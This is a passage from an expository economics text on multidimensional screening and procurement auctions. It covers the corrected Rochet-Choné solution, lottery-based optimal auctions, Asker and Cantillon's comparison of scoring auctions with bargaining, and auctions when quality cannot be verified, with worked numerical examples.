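For instance, customers with tastes (5, 5.5), (5.25, 5.25) and (5.5, 5) all get a product with both qualities at 4.375. Along this bunch, the marginal losses are 0.625 at each end and add up to −1.25 in between. The seller would like to give the customers in the middle more utility and those at the ends less. But *U* is linear along the bunch, so this change would make it concave there, and *U* must be convex. No permitted change is profitable, so the bunch passes the test.

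Customers with a total below 10.10 buy nothing. In this solution, another 33% of customers are bunched and can choose only among basic products whose two qualities are equal. The remaining two-thirds each get a product of their own.

The solution for the lower bunches is correct, but the straight line that separates the bunches from the individual products is not, as McCann and Zhang (2023) prove in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*. The line meets the left edge of the square at about (5, 5.816), where both qualities should equal 5. Directly above, at the top edge, the second quality should equal 6, so it would have to rise by 1 while *t*₂ rises by only 0.184. But above the line the two rates of increase add up to 3, and neither can be negative because of convexity, so the second quality can rise by at most 0.55.

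Rochet and Choné had overlooked a group of customers near the left and bottom edges. Numerical solutions by Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg in 2010, and later by Jean-Marie Mirebeau, had already shown a more complicated boundary. In the corrected solution, the lower bunches still run straight across the square, and their products don't depend on which quality a customer prefers. McCann and Zhang call this blunt bunching, a term from work on taxation by Job Boerma, Aleh Tsyvinski and Alexander Zimin. Above these bunches, near each of the two edges, is a region of targeted bunching, where bunches start at the edge and end inside the square, at angles that change from one bunch to the next. Their products depend on how much customers care about their preferred quality, but not on small differences in their taste for the other one.

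Rochet and Choné described the set of products as a square of individual products with a straight line of basic ones attached to its corner. Rochet's survey describes the corrected shape as a stingray, with smooth curves where the tail joins the body. Keen customers still get more variety than reluctant ones.

The companion paper *A Duality and Free Boundary Approach to Adverse Selection* (McCann and Zhang, 2023) shows how to confirm a proposed solution. It pairs the seller's problem with a minimization problem in which every candidate sets an upper limit on profit. If a menu earns exactly as much as one of these limits, it must be the best. The method does not produce the menu, because the boundary between bunched and individual products is also unknown.

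McCann, Rankin and Zhang then studied how the solution changes as the square moves away from the origin. At first there is no bunching among paying customers, then targeted bunching appears, and eventually blunt bunching appears as well. They confirm the corrected solution for squares that start at about 4.1 or higher, which includes the example here. They also prove that no single product other than "buy nothing" goes to a positive share of customers. Each bunch of paying customers is a thin line of types, although together the bunches can cover a large part of the market.

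The calculation that refutes the straight boundary assumes that product quality varies continuously up to the edge of the square, which mathematicians proved only in 2026. A 2001 paper had claimed this, but Chen, Figalli and Zhang (2026), in *Global regularity and free boundary geometry in the planar Choné-Rochet model*, point out that the 2001 argument covers only the interior. They prove continuity up to the edge for every bounded convex region in the plane. They also show that, where bunches end inside the region in the ordinary way, the boundary between bunched and individual products is a smooth curve without corners or cusps. McCann, O'Brien and Rankin (2026), in *On the Hausdorff dimension and singularities of the monopolist's free boundary curve*, had independently reached a similar conclusion about the boundary that allowed for isolated exceptional points.

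These theorems concern two evenly distributed tastes and the simplest possible cost function. After almost three decades, we have a verified description of the solution to the standard example, but no explicit price list. An auction designer must also decide who wins, so the monopolist's problem is the special case with one bidder.

### When several parameters act like one

Some problems with many private parameters are much easier than the square. Zheng identifies a class in which a second-score auction with a minimum score is the best of all mechanisms. Suppose a winning bidder gains *a*₁√*x*₁ + *a*₂√*x*₂ from two provisions of a contract, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are private, and each unit of either provision costs the auctioneer the same. For a given total amount *b* of provisions, the most that the bidder can gain is

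√(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) · √*b*.

Bidders with parameters (3, 4) and (5, 0) both gain 5√*b*. The (3, 4) bidder takes 36% of the total as the first provision and 64% as the second, while the (5, 0) bidder takes only the first. The auctioneer cares only about the total, so it has no reason to distinguish between them when their scores are equal.

This works only if the mix of a bidder's parameters is also independent of their overall size. If bidders with lopsided parameters tended to be weaker, the auctioneer would want to treat them differently. Zheng also assumes that virtual values rise with the combined parameter. The factory and the workshop in the earlier examples do not fit this pattern, because changing the points for quality changes which of them is stronger.

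### A lottery over Vickrey-type rules

Another approach is to compute the best auction instead of deriving a formula for it. In 2012, Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg showed in *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* that even very complicated optimal auctions have a simple structure. It builds on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several items and chooses the division of items that bidders value most in total, as in the earlier example of two builders competing for a road and a bridge. The optimal auction replaces each bidder's reported values with transformed ones, then chooses the division with the highest total transformed value. In general, it must also draw the transformation at random from a list, so the result is a lottery over Vickrey-type rules.

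In the example with two goods, such a transformation divides the rent of the customer with two high values equally between the two types with one high value that this customer might pose as. A good worth 2 still counts as 2, but a good worth 1 counts as −½ if the other good is also worth 1, and as ½ if the other is worth 2. Allocating every good with a positive transformed value gives both goods to every type except the lowest, as does selling the bundle at 3. The positive transformed values add up to 2.25 per customer on average, and no menu can earn more, even with lotteries.

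If the seller had only one good, a customer's value of 1 for it would always be worth 0 to the seller. With two goods, how much one good is worth to the seller depends on how much the customer values the other.

In their proof, Cai and colleagues list, for every bidder and every type, the chance of receiving each item. Each list is a point, and the lists that an auction can produce form a many-sided solid. Each corner of the solid is the best point for some set of weights on the items, and a Vickrey-type rule finds it by maximizing with those weights. Any other point is an average of corners, so a lottery over the corresponding rules achieves it.

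This also makes the computation manageable. With ten bidders and 100 possible types each, there are 100¹⁰ combinations of types, but the method tracks only 1,000 bidder types. If bidders value a set of items at the sum of the separate values, the running time grows moderately with the number of items and types, as long as finding the best division of items is also manageable. The result comes as close to the optimum as the designer wishes.

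This approach has other drawbacks. The theorem about computation requires a finite list of types and a known probability for each. Truthful reporting is best only on average, and only when the other bidders also report truthfully, so the auction loses the dominant strategies that made Vickrey's format attractive. An algorithm produces these transformations, whereas Myerson's has a formula that a seller can publish and explain. Randomness is also unavoidable in general, even with two items and a single customer.

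### A clock auction for two products

Loertscher and Muir show that a lottery does not have to make bidding difficult. In their model, a seller has two products at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and each buyer wants one of them. A buyer at position *x* values the left product at *v* − *x* and the right product at *v* − (1 − *x*). One of their examples is airlines that prefer morning or evening landing slots.

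If *v* is below one-half, nobody has a positive value for both products, and two separate auctions are best. Above one-half, the best mechanism sometimes chooses at random which product a buyer in the middle gets. Suppose *v* is 1 and there is one buyer, who is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. If the seller charges 0.5 for either product, it always makes a sale and earns 0.5, the most it can earn with a single price. The seller can instead charge 0.75 for a product of the buyer's choice and 0.5 for a ticket for one of the two at random. The ticket is worth exactly 0.5 wherever the buyer is. Buyers in the middle half of the line take it, those nearer the ends pay 0.75, and the seller earns 0.625 on average.

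With several buyers, the seller can use a two-stage auction. Buyers first state whether they insist on one of the products or are flexible. If too many want the same product, its price rises until enough of them drop out. Flexible buyers do nothing more and receive whatever the rules assign them, sometimes by lot. Every buyer has a dominant strategy. Buyers with strong preferences pay more to avoid the lottery, just as the low-cost supplier in the ironing example accepted less to avoid the coin toss.

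The bunch in the middle appears here for every distribution of positions, whereas in Myerson's auctions bunching comes from an irregular distribution. Buyers near the left end are tempted to exaggerate their distance from it, and buyers near the right end are tempted to understate it. The buyers with the least to gain are somewhere in between, and where depends on the auction's rules. Similarly, in Rochet and Choné's problem, the seller does not know in advance which types will be tempted to pose as which others. But Loertscher and Muir can still iron along a line because each buyer's position is a single number. If buyers also differed privately in *v*, the types would fill a region of the plane.

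## The buyer's best mechanism with two private costs, and how close a scoring auction comes

To find the buyer's best mechanism when suppliers have two private costs, Asker and Cantillon consider only the four corners of the region of possible types. A supplier's fixed cost is either low or high, and so is its marginal cost of quality. A strong firm has two low costs and a weak firm has two high ones. A factory has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost, and a workshop has the reverse.

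In Asker and Cantillon's main example, the buyer values quality at 3√*q* and marginal cost is 1 or 2. They set the low fixed cost at 1. Here it is zero and the high fixed cost is *g*, which raises all the buyer's gains below by 1 and changes nothing else. The efficient quality is 2.25 for strong firms and factories, and 0.5625 for workshops and weak firms. The largest total gain is 2.25 with a strong firm, 2.25 − *g* with a factory, 1.125 with a workshop and 1.125 − *g* with a weak firm. The gap *g* can be anything up to 1.125, where a factory and a workshop create equal gains. Unless stated otherwise, two suppliers compete, and each is equally likely to be any of the four types.

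A mechanism gives each of the four types a chance of winning, a quality to deliver and an expected payment. The buyer chooses these 12 numbers subject to 31 constraints. Four participation constraints ensure that no type makes a loss, and 12 incentive constraints ensure that no type gains by posing as one of the three others. The other 15 are feasibility constraints, one for each possible group of types. The probability that a member of the group wins can't exceed the probability that at least one supplier belongs to the group. For example, at least one of the two suppliers is strong with probability 7/16, so strong firms can't win more than 7/16 of all contracts. The model also requires the buyer to buy from one of the suppliers.

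### Whom a factory wants to imitate

The efficient mechanism ranks strong firms first, then factories, workshops and weak firms, and breaks ties by coin toss. Against one rival, these four types win with probability 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, respectively. We assume the buyer pays as little as the incentive constraints allow.

A weak firm then earns nothing. A workshop could pose as a weak firm and save *g* whenever it won, so it must earn *g*/8.

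A factory has two tempting disguises. If it poses as a weak firm, it wins one time in eight and supplies 0.5625 units of quality for 1 less per unit than a weak firm would, so it expects to earn

0.5625/8 = 0.070.

If it poses as a workshop, it collects the workshop's rent of *g*/8. It also wins three times in eight, and each time it saves 0.5625 on quality but spends *g* more on setting up. It therefore expects to earn

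*g*/8 + ⅜(0.5625 − *g*).

The factory earns ¼(0.5625 − *g*) more by posing as a workshop than by posing as a weak firm, so it prefers to pose as a workshop when the gap *g* is below 0.5625 and as a weak firm when the gap is above it. At a gap of 0.3, it would earn 0.136 as a workshop and 0.070 as a weak firm. At a gap of 0.9, it would lose 0.014 as a workshop and still earn 0.070 as a weak firm.

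At a gap of 0.5625, a factory and a workshop have the same cost of producing the workshop's quality. When the gap is smaller, the factory can produce that quality more cheaply, so it would like to win as often as a workshop does. When the gap is larger, the workshop's pay doesn't cover enough of the factory's extra fixed cost, so the factory prefers the weak firm's contract, which it would win less often but which pays for a high fixed cost.

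In the efficient mechanism, a strong firm's most profitable lie is always pretending to be the factory, which would save it *g* with probability 5/8. Its rent is therefore the factory's rent plus 5*g*/8. Each 0.1 increase in the gap lowers the buyer's expected gain by 0.05 when the gap is below 0.5625 and by 0.075 when it is above.

These temptations depend on the qualities and winning chances, so Asker and Cantillon start from the efficient mechanism and improve it step by step. They adjust qualities and chances until some type becomes indifferent between reporting truthfully and imitating another type it had not been tempted to imitate before, then continue with that constraint added. The paper's *Online Appendix* works through every branch of this process and finds that the solutions fall into 13 patterns.

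### What the best mechanism looks like

When the gap is 1, the buyer first cuts the weak firm's quality, because the rents of both factories and strong firms depend on it. These two types make up half of all suppliers and weak firms make up a quarter, so removing a unit of quality from weak firms saves the buyer 2 in rent per weak firm. On this basis, the best quality for a weak firm is 0.14.

The buyer wants workshops to beat factories, even though a factory would create the larger total gain. Hiring a factory creates a total gain of 1.25, but raising factories' chance of winning also raises the rent of strong firms, by 1 per unit of probability. Strong firms are as common as factories, so the buyer subtracts the full 1. That leaves a factory worth 0.25 to the buyer, compared with 1.125 for a workshop.

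But if workshops win five times in eight and deliver quality 0.5625, strong firms will pose as workshops. To prevent this, the buyer reduces the workshop's quality to 0.43. The buyer can also raise the weak firm's quality slightly, to 0.16, because a strong firm's rent now depends partly on the workshop's terms and less on the weak firm's.

| | Strong | Factory | Workshop | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
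| Efficient mechanism: chance of winning | 7/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Efficient mechanism: quality | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Buyer-optimal mechanism: chance of winning | 7/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Buyer-optimal mechanism: quality | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

These changes reduce the total gain by only 0.04, from 1.59 to 1.56, but they reduce suppliers' profits by 0.17. The buyer's gain rises from 1.15 to 1.29.

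Unlike in Che's model, the best qualities also depend on the number of bidders. With a third supplier, the workshop's quality falls to 0.33 and the weak firm's rises to 0.20. With two suppliers, a workshop is 1.7 times as likely to win as a factory, but with three it is 2.7 times as likely. This makes posing as a workshop more attractive to a strong firm relative to posing as a factory, so the buyer has to make the workshop's contract less appealing. The chance of winning cancels out in Che's formula but not here, because the incentive constraints here compare different types' chances of winning.

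Sometimes the buyer even favors the weakest type. Suppose that 40% of suppliers are strong, 40% are weak, 10% are factories and 10% are workshops, and the gap is 0.8. There are now four strong firms for every factory, so letting factories win is very expensive. A factory creates a total gain of 1.45, but after subtracting the rents of strong firms it is worth −1.75 to the buyer, compared with −0.31 for a weak firm. (If having the job done were worth another 5 to the buyer, both figures would be positive and the comparison would be the same.) Once the buyer has adjusted qualities so that suppliers report their types truthfully, the best mechanism gives the contract to the weak firm in 42% of its contests with a factory.

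Asker and Cantillon conclude that the best mechanism, unlike the one in Che's model, has no systematic bias against quality. The distortion is certainly less uniform. In some patterns the buyer reduces only the weak firm's quality, and in others only the workshop's. Strong firms always deliver the efficient quality, and so do factories, except possibly when the gap is so wide that a workshop creates a larger gain than a factory. In that case, which Asker and Cantillon mostly leave aside, the buyer may ask the factory for more than the efficient quality.

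For gaps up to 1.125, however, their own tables show a downward bias in average quality. No type delivers more than its efficient quality, and any shift in who wins favors suppliers with high marginal costs, who deliver less. With a gap of 1 and equally common types, average quality falls from 1.83 to 1.55.

### What a single score can reach

Fixed cost doesn't affect the quality a supplier offers under a quasilinear scoring rule, so a scoring auction can't get a quality of 0.43 from a workshop and 0.16 from a weak firm.

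The scoring rule also cannot favor the weak firm. A workshop can match any quality a weak firm offers at a lower price, and a factory has the same fixed cost as a weak firm but a lower marginal cost, so both always have higher break-even scores than the weak firm. For similar reasons, a strong firm's break-even score is the highest. The rule can therefore affect only the order of the factory and the workshop.

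Changing the points usually changes both quality and this order. At a gap of 1.125, a factory and a workshop tie if points equal the buyer's value. If the buyer awards 2.4√*q* points instead of 3√*q*, the factory lowers its quality from 2.25 to 1.44 and the workshop from 0.5625 to 0.36. Their break-even scores fall from 1.125 to 0.315 for the factory and 0.72 for the workshop. The change therefore gives workshops a clear advantage over factories, though the buyer may have wanted only to reduce quality.

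A less smooth schedule can partly separate the two effects. Suppose the gap is 1, and the buyer awards a fixed number of points for quality 0.41, extra points for quality 2.25, and nothing for any other level. With 2 extra points, factories choose 2.25, workshops choose 0.41, and workshops rank ahead. With 3 extra points, each type chooses the same quality as before, but factories rank ahead. Either order is possible as long as the gap lies between the lower quality and the higher one. Asker and Cantillon use such a schedule to prove which outcomes a score can produce.

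The best scoring auction for a gap of 1 ranks workshops ahead of factories, as the best mechanism does. In this auction, workshops and weak firms both offer a quality of 0.41, which is close to ideal for workshops but far too high for weak firms. The buyer loses only 0.02 as a result, because weak firms rarely win.

### How much the buyer loses

Reporting such a loss as a percentage of the buyer's gain would be misleading, because the percentage depends on the low fixed cost. When that cost is zero, the best mechanism raises the buyer's gain by 12%, from 1.148 to 1.287. When it is 1, the same improvement nearly doubles the gain, from 0.148 to 0.287. Asker and Cantillon avoid this problem by measuring the strategic surplus, the difference between the buyer's gain in the best mechanism and in the efficient one. The best scoring auction captures 86% of this surplus here, whatever the low fixed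 cost is.

| Gap | Efficient mechanism | Best scoring auction | Best mechanism | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.633 | 1.719 | 1.719 | 100% |
| 0.585 | 1.460 | 1.474 | 1.496 | 39% |
| 1 | 1.148 | 1.268 | 1.287 | 86% |

At a gap of 0.25, the best mechanism requires the same quality, also 0.25, from workshops and weak firms, so a score can match it exactly. The share is lowest near a gap of 0.5625, where the factory is almost indifferent between its two disguises. A score can do little to reduce rents there, because changing one quality also changes the other. But the strategic surplus is also small there, so the buyer loses 0.022 when the share is 39%, compared with 0.020 when the share is 86%.

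Asker and Cantillon ran 28 such experiments with two suppliers, varying the mix of types and some other numbers, and tried 201 gaps in each. The average share captured ranged from 60.4% to 98.0%. The table shows six of the mixes, along with results for a bargaining procedure described below.

| Strong / factory / workshop / weak (% of suppliers) | Scoring: average share | Scoring: lowest share | Bargaining: average share |
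|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 82.5% | 38.9% | −152.7% |
| 35 / 15 / 15 / 35 | 90.1% | 75.6% | −7.2% |
| 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 82.3% | 59.3% | 55.9% |
| 15 / 35 / 35 / 15 | 68.5% | 19.1% | −365.0% |
| 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 | 60.4% | 12.7% | −591.8% |
| 40 / 10 / 40 / 10 | 98.0% | 84.4% | −61.4% |

Scoring does worst when fixed and marginal costs are negatively correlated, so that most suppliers are factories or workshops. This case is furthest from Che's model, in which a single parameter ranks all suppliers. The averages give every gap equal weight, so they don't predict what a particular buyer would achieve.

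The figures also describe the best scoring rule, which requires the same detailed knowledge of costs as the best mechanism. So Asker and Cantillon tried a cruder rule that counts quality at 95% of its true value. It captures about 60% of the strategic surplus when it changes who wins. When the winners stay the same, it may do better or worse than the efficient mechanism.

With equally common types, this rule puts workshops ahead of factories once the gap exceeds 1.015. In a 2006 version of the paper, Asker and Cantillon report that the share captured starts at 14%, climbs to 38%, drops sharply, and then jumps when the gap reaches about 1. They infer that a buyer gains more from changing who wins than from changing quality. They advise professional buyers to use a scoring auction, shading the points slightly if they can commit to the rule and announcing their true preferences if they can't.

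The calculations are hard to apply directly to a plain second-score auction. With only four types, there are gaps between neighboring break-even scores, so a plain auction leaves suppliers more profit than they need to bid honestly. Asker and Cantillon remove the excess with down payments that depend on the supplier's type, and they describe these payments as an artifact of the four-type model. With a gap of 1 and points equal to value, the buyer gets 0.78 on average from a plain second-score auction and 1.15 with the down payments. The published shares therefore measure how well a score selects winners and qualities, assuming the buyer can also collect these payments.

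### Bargaining with one supplier at a time

Many buyers negotiate instead of holding an auction. In Asker and Cantillon's model of negotiation, the buyer approaches suppliers one after another, makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and can't return to a supplier who has refused. The model gives the buyer all the bargaining power, so its results are an upper limit on what a buyer can achieve by negotiating this way.

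With two suppliers, equally common types and a gap of 1, the buyer does best to offer the first supplier a choice between quality 2.25 at a price of 3.25 and quality 0.5625 at a price of 1.125. Strong firms and factories take the larger contract, workshops take the smaller one, and weak firms refuse both. If the first supplier refuses, the buyer has to offer the second one terms that even a weak firm would accept: quality 0.25 at a price of 1.5 or quality 2.25 at a price of 3.5. The buyer gains 1.03 on average, less than the 1.15 it would get from the efficient mechanism.

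The procedure has two weaknesses. If the first supplier is a workshop, it gets the job even when the second is a strong firm. And because a fixed cost reduces the profit from every offer equally, the buyer can only separate a strong firm from a factory by setting terms that the factory refuses.

In 19 experiments with 101 gaps each, the average share of the strategic surplus ranged from −591.8% to 55.9%. A negative share means bargaining did worse than the efficient mechanism. Bargaining matched the best mechanism when the gap was zero, because there was no fixed cost to discover. It also did fairly well when 80% of suppliers were either strong or weak, because such a population is close to having a single private parameter.

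The comparison with bargaining also depends on the down payments. In the example, bargaining yields 1.03, less than the efficient mechanism but more than the 0.78 from a plain second-score auction. A buyer who knows that only four cost pairs are possible can tailor its offers to them, but a plain auction doesn't use that knowledge. So when the auctioneer can't charge suppliers different down payments, the ranking of scoring over bargaining is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

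Asker and Cantillon also let the buyer make one last offer to either supplier after both have refused. This small amount of direct competition helps the buyer greatly, at least in the buyer's best equilibrium. On average the buyer still does worse than with the best scoring auction, though at some gaps it does better. The game often has several equilibria, because suppliers may hold different beliefs about whom the buyer will call back. Some are much worse for the buyer than others, and the buyer can't commit in advance to the behavior that supports the best one.

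Much of what practitioners call negotiation may involve competition of this kind, and Asker and Cantillon suggest that this is one reason negotiation is popular. Buyers may also negotiate for reasons outside the model, such as not yet knowing what they want or expecting to revise the contract later.

### From four types to many

The qualitative results should hold in richer models. The best mechanism depends on the number of bidders and treats suppliers with equal marginal costs differently because the mechanism itself affects which other types a supplier is tempted to imitate. Work on multidimensional screening shows that this problem gets worse with more types. Asker and Cantillon also conjecture that scoring would keep its advantage over bargaining, since a scoring auction always picks the supplier with the highest break-even score, while bargaining with one supplier at a time leads to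 more mistakes when suppliers vary more.

The percentages are less likely to carry over. In the four-type model, no supplier has a marginal cost between 1 and 2, so the buyer could choose between 2 and 3 extra points without affecting quality. The buyer loses this freedom if marginal costs can take every value from 1 to 2. The qualities chosen by suppliers across that range then fix the difference in score between the two ends, just as qualities fixed the winner's profit in Che's model. The qualities that the buyer wants therefore determine how factories rank against workshops. The best mechanism also faces more incentive constraints in that case, so we cannot tell from the four-type results whether the share captured would rise or fall.

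The down payments disappear with continuous costs, because the constraints between neighboring types determine every supplier's rent up to a constant. A plain second-score auction with points equal to value then gives the buyer as much as any efficient mechanism that leaves the worst type no profit. Requiring the buyer to always buy also becomes more restrictive, because a buyer facing many types often prefers to exclude the worst.

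The choice of procedure matters less as the number of suppliers grows, because the chance of finding a strong firm approaches 1 and the buyer's gain approaches the full 2.25 under every procedure. Asker and Cantillon used two suppliers because the choice makes the most difference in that case.

Another simplification is to allow a whole range of firms but place them along a line. In *Procurement with specialized firms*, Boone and Schottmüller (2011) study suppliers that differ in one parameter, where those that are cheaper at low quality are more expensive at high quality. The line runs from workshops to factories and leaves out strong and weak firms. They find that in the best mechanism, a range of firms with different costs earns no profit. They also find a simple way to implement that mechanism if the largest total gain rises steadily along the line. Specialization alone therefore doesn't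 rule out a simple solution. The four-type model is harder because the buyer couldn't be certain of a supplier's marginal cost even if it knew the supplier's fixed cost.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the cost distribution

In all these calculations, the buyer knows how common each type is. Mori (2006), in *Design of Reasonable Multidimensional Auctions Under Regulator Ignorance*, studies what a public authority can do without that knowledge. The authority awards a contract for a public service, and firms bid a tariff for customers and a subsidy from the authority. Each firm's fixed and marginal costs are private. Since the authority can't calculate averages over types, Mori looks for a scoring rule that is at least as good as any other for every possible combination of costs.

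Such a rule exists when all firms have the same marginal cost, and it awards points equal to value. In the earlier example, the buyer values quality at 3√*q*. If two firms have a marginal cost of 1 and fixed costs of 0 and 0.5, both choose the same quality under any quasilinear rule. The winner must match the runner-up's score with that quality, so it charges exactly what the job would cost the runner-up. The buyer therefore gains the value of the quality minus the runner-up's cost, and this difference is largest at the efficient quality. With 3√*q* points, the winner delivers quality 2.25 for 2.75 and the buyer gains 1.75. With 2.4√*q* points, it delivers quality 1.44 for 1.94 and the buyer gains 1.66.

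When marginal costs differ, the winner and the runner-up choose different qualities, and this argument fails. In the earlier example with *θ* of 1 or 2, lowering the points helped the buyer when a strong supplier faced a weak one and hurt it when both were weak, so the better rule depends on how often each case occurs. Mori proves that if any two firms' cost curves cross at most once after adding fixed costs, no second-score rule is best in every case unless all marginal costs are equal.

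Equal marginal costs are plausible for some services. Mori's example is a bus contract that fixes the routes and timetable. Fuel use and tire wear hardly differ between operators, but some operators can be organized much more efficiently than others. Waste collection may be similar. If marginal costs differ only slightly, Mori expects the same rule to be approximately optimal, but does not prove it.

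Mori also makes a stronger claim, that when firms have equal marginal costs and independent fixed costs from the same distribution, both first-score and second-score auctions with points equal to value are the best of all mechanisms, whatever the distribution. But the proof covers only auctions in which the firm with the lowest fixed cost wins, and it takes any limits on bids as given. A buyer who knows the distribution can often do better by setting a price limit. If virtual costs fall over some range, a coin toss between certain firms can also save money, as in the ironing example. A buyer who doesn't know the distribution can still rely on the narrower result about the choice of points in a second-score auction.

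Even this requires the authority to know what it values. If demand for a new service is unknown, the authority can't calculate what a lower tariff is worth to customers. For a parking lot with a fixed number of spaces, Mori suggests scoring each bid by the subsidy plus the tariff times full capacity, which is the most that citizens could pay. Mori criticizes a method from a 1996 regulation in Tuscany that averages the percentage cuts offered on each item. Applied to a tariff and a subsidy, it would trade a percentage cut in the price per use against a percentage cut in the total subsidy without estimating how many people will use the service.

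## When the quality of a service is private and cannot be verified

A second-score auction works because the winner has to keep its promise. In the earlier contest between the factory and the workshop, where quality *q* earns 3√*q* points, competition gives the buyer a gain of 1.125.

Suppose that nobody can check the quality and that the tender allows promises of up to 4 units. Both firms promise 4 units and plan to deliver nothing. Every offer then scores 6 minus its price, so the winner matches the runner-up's score by charging the runner-up's price. The factory still has to cover its set-up cost, so it asks for 1.125. The workshop has no set-up cost, so it asks for nothing and wins. The buyer pays it the factory's price of 1.125 and receives nothing.

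Most of the theory avoids this extreme by treating quality as a fixed trait of the supplier, such as a contractor's skill. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of custom software and transport systems, whose stability or reliability may become clear only long after the buyer has signed. Suppliers in these models can't cheat on quality, and bidding their true cost in a second-price auction is still a dominant strategy. But an honest bid reveals only the supplier's cost, and a low cost may be a sign of poor work.

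### Why suppliers with equal costs look the same

Suppose two contractors would each spend 3 on a job, and the buyer values one's work at 4 and the other's at 8. Whatever procedure the buyer uses, each bid or answer leads to a probability *P* of winning and an expected payment *T*. If the buyer pays before it learns the quality, both contractors expect a profit of *T* − 3*P*. They therefore rank all bids and answers the same way, and any choice that is best for one is also best for the other. A longer questionnaire or a larger menu of contracts doesn't help, because the better contractor still has no reason to choose differently.

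The one exception is when the buyer pays exactly 3. Neither contractor then makes a profit, so neither loses anything by admitting that its work is poor. But at a price of 3.01, each will claim that its work is good.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show why such indifference helps little when private information varies continuously. A supplier's expected profit falls with its cost at a rate equal to its chance of winning, just as it rises with the pseudotype in a scoring auction. Quality doesn't affect this profit, so it can't affect the chance of winning either, except at isolated costs where the profit curve has a kink. From this they derive an impossibility theorem: no mechanism can be efficient if the best decision depends on private information that matters to others but not to the participant who holds it.

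The buyer can still learn something about quality from cost, because the two may be related. Zhang shows that the buyer's problem depends only on the average value of the work at each cost. If half of the contractors with a cost of 3 do work worth 4 and the other half do work worth 8, the buyer can treat the work of each as worth 6.

### When a random choice beats an auction

Suppose half of all suppliers have a cost of 1 and do work worth 2 to the buyer, while the other half have a cost of 3 and do work worth 6. Two suppliers compete, and the buyer can either hold a second-price auction or pick one at random and pay it 3.

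| Suppliers' costs | Probability | Buyer's gain, second-price auction | Buyer's gain, random choice at a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ¼ | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | ½ | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | ¼ | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1 |

The buyer loses money in the auction when the suppliers differ, because the cheap supplier wins and the buyer pays it 3 for work worth 2. If the buyer chose at random instead, it would hire the expensive supplier half of the time in these cases and gain 3 each time it did.

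The buyer would like to hire the expensive supplier every time, but no mechanism can make that supplier more likely to win than the cheap one. Let *P*₁ and *T*₁ be the chance of winning and the expected payment for a supplier with a cost of 1, and *P*₃ and *T*₃ those for a supplier with a cost of 3. Neither type will pose as the other if

*T*₁ − *P*₁ ≥ *T*₃ − *P*₃

and

*T*₃ − 3*P*₃ ≥ *T*₁ − 3*P*₁.

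Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves *P*₁ ≥ *P*₃. At best, the buyer can make the two chances equal, which leads to a lottery, as in the ironing example.

The constraint limits efficiency as well as the buyer's gain. An expensive supplier creates a total gain of 3 and a cheap one a total gain of 1. Always hiring an expensive supplier when one is available would create 2.5 on average. The random choice creates 2, the most any mechanism can achieve here, and the auction creates 1.5.

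With these numbers, a modified auction can raise the buyer's average gain to 1, the same as in the lottery. When a cheap supplier beats an expensive one, the buyer pays the winner 2 instead of 3. The cheap supplier then earns 1, the same as it would earn on average by posing as expensive and tying at a price of 3, so honest bidding is still a dominant strategy.

The two procedures tie because of the rents that cheap suppliers earn. Cheap and expensive suppliers are equally common, so each time the buyer hires an expensive one, it has to leave 2 more in rent to cheap ones on average. The buyer's gain from an expensive supplier is therefore 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, the same as its gain of 2 − 1 = 1 from a cheap one. The two types have the same virtual surplus, so it makes no difference to the buyer which one wins.

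If the expensive supplier's work is worth 7 instead of 6, its virtual surplus is 2 and the lottery is strictly best. The buyer gains 1.5 from the lottery, 1.25 from the modified auction and 0.75 from the plain second-price auction. Adding a third supplier to the plain auction lowers the buyer's gain to 0.625, because the winner is more likely to be a cheap supplier. With very many suppliers, the gain approaches 1, because the buyer almost always gets poor work at a price equal to its cost. The lottery gives the buyer 1.5 regardless of how many suppliers take part.

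### When auctions are the wrong tool

Manelli and Vincent (1995) founded the study of this problem with *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient in procurement and that the best mechanism is often to make each potential supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. In the abstract of a 1992 version, they wrote that auctions typically deliver the lowest quality and are optimal for the buyer or for society in only a small class of cases.

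If the offered price covers the highest possible cost, the first supplier approached accepts, so approaching suppliers in random order amounts to choosing one at random. Avoiding price competition in this way can help the buyer when the contract can't specify quality. Bargaining with one supplier at a time usually did badly in Asker and Cantillon's calculations, but those assumed that the contract could specify quality.

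Whether an auction or a random choice is better depends on how fast quality rises with cost. Zhang restates Manelli and Vincent's answer for suppliers that look alike to the buyer in terms of the virtual surplus. A second-price auction with a suitable reserve price is best for the buyer if the virtual surplus falls as cost rises, and a random choice is best if it rises.

Suppose that each supplier's cost *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the supplier's work is worth 2 + *kc*. Virtual cost is then 2*c*, so the virtual surplus, 2 + *kc* − 2*c*, rises with cost when *k* is above 2. But the total gain, 2 + *kc* − *c*, rises with cost when *k* is above 1. The following figures are for two suppliers, with a price of 1 when the supplier is chosen at random.

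| Rise in value per unit of cost (*k*) | Buyer's gain: auction | Buyer's gain: random choice | Total gain: auction | Total gain: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.75 |

In the middle row, expensive suppliers create larger total gains, but the buyer still prefers the auction because it pays lower prices. A buyer that cares only about its own gain will therefore sometimes use an auction when a lottery would be more efficient. In the top row, better work costs more than it is worth, so the auction produces larger gains both for the buyer and in total, even though nobody can verify quality.

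### A floor under the bids

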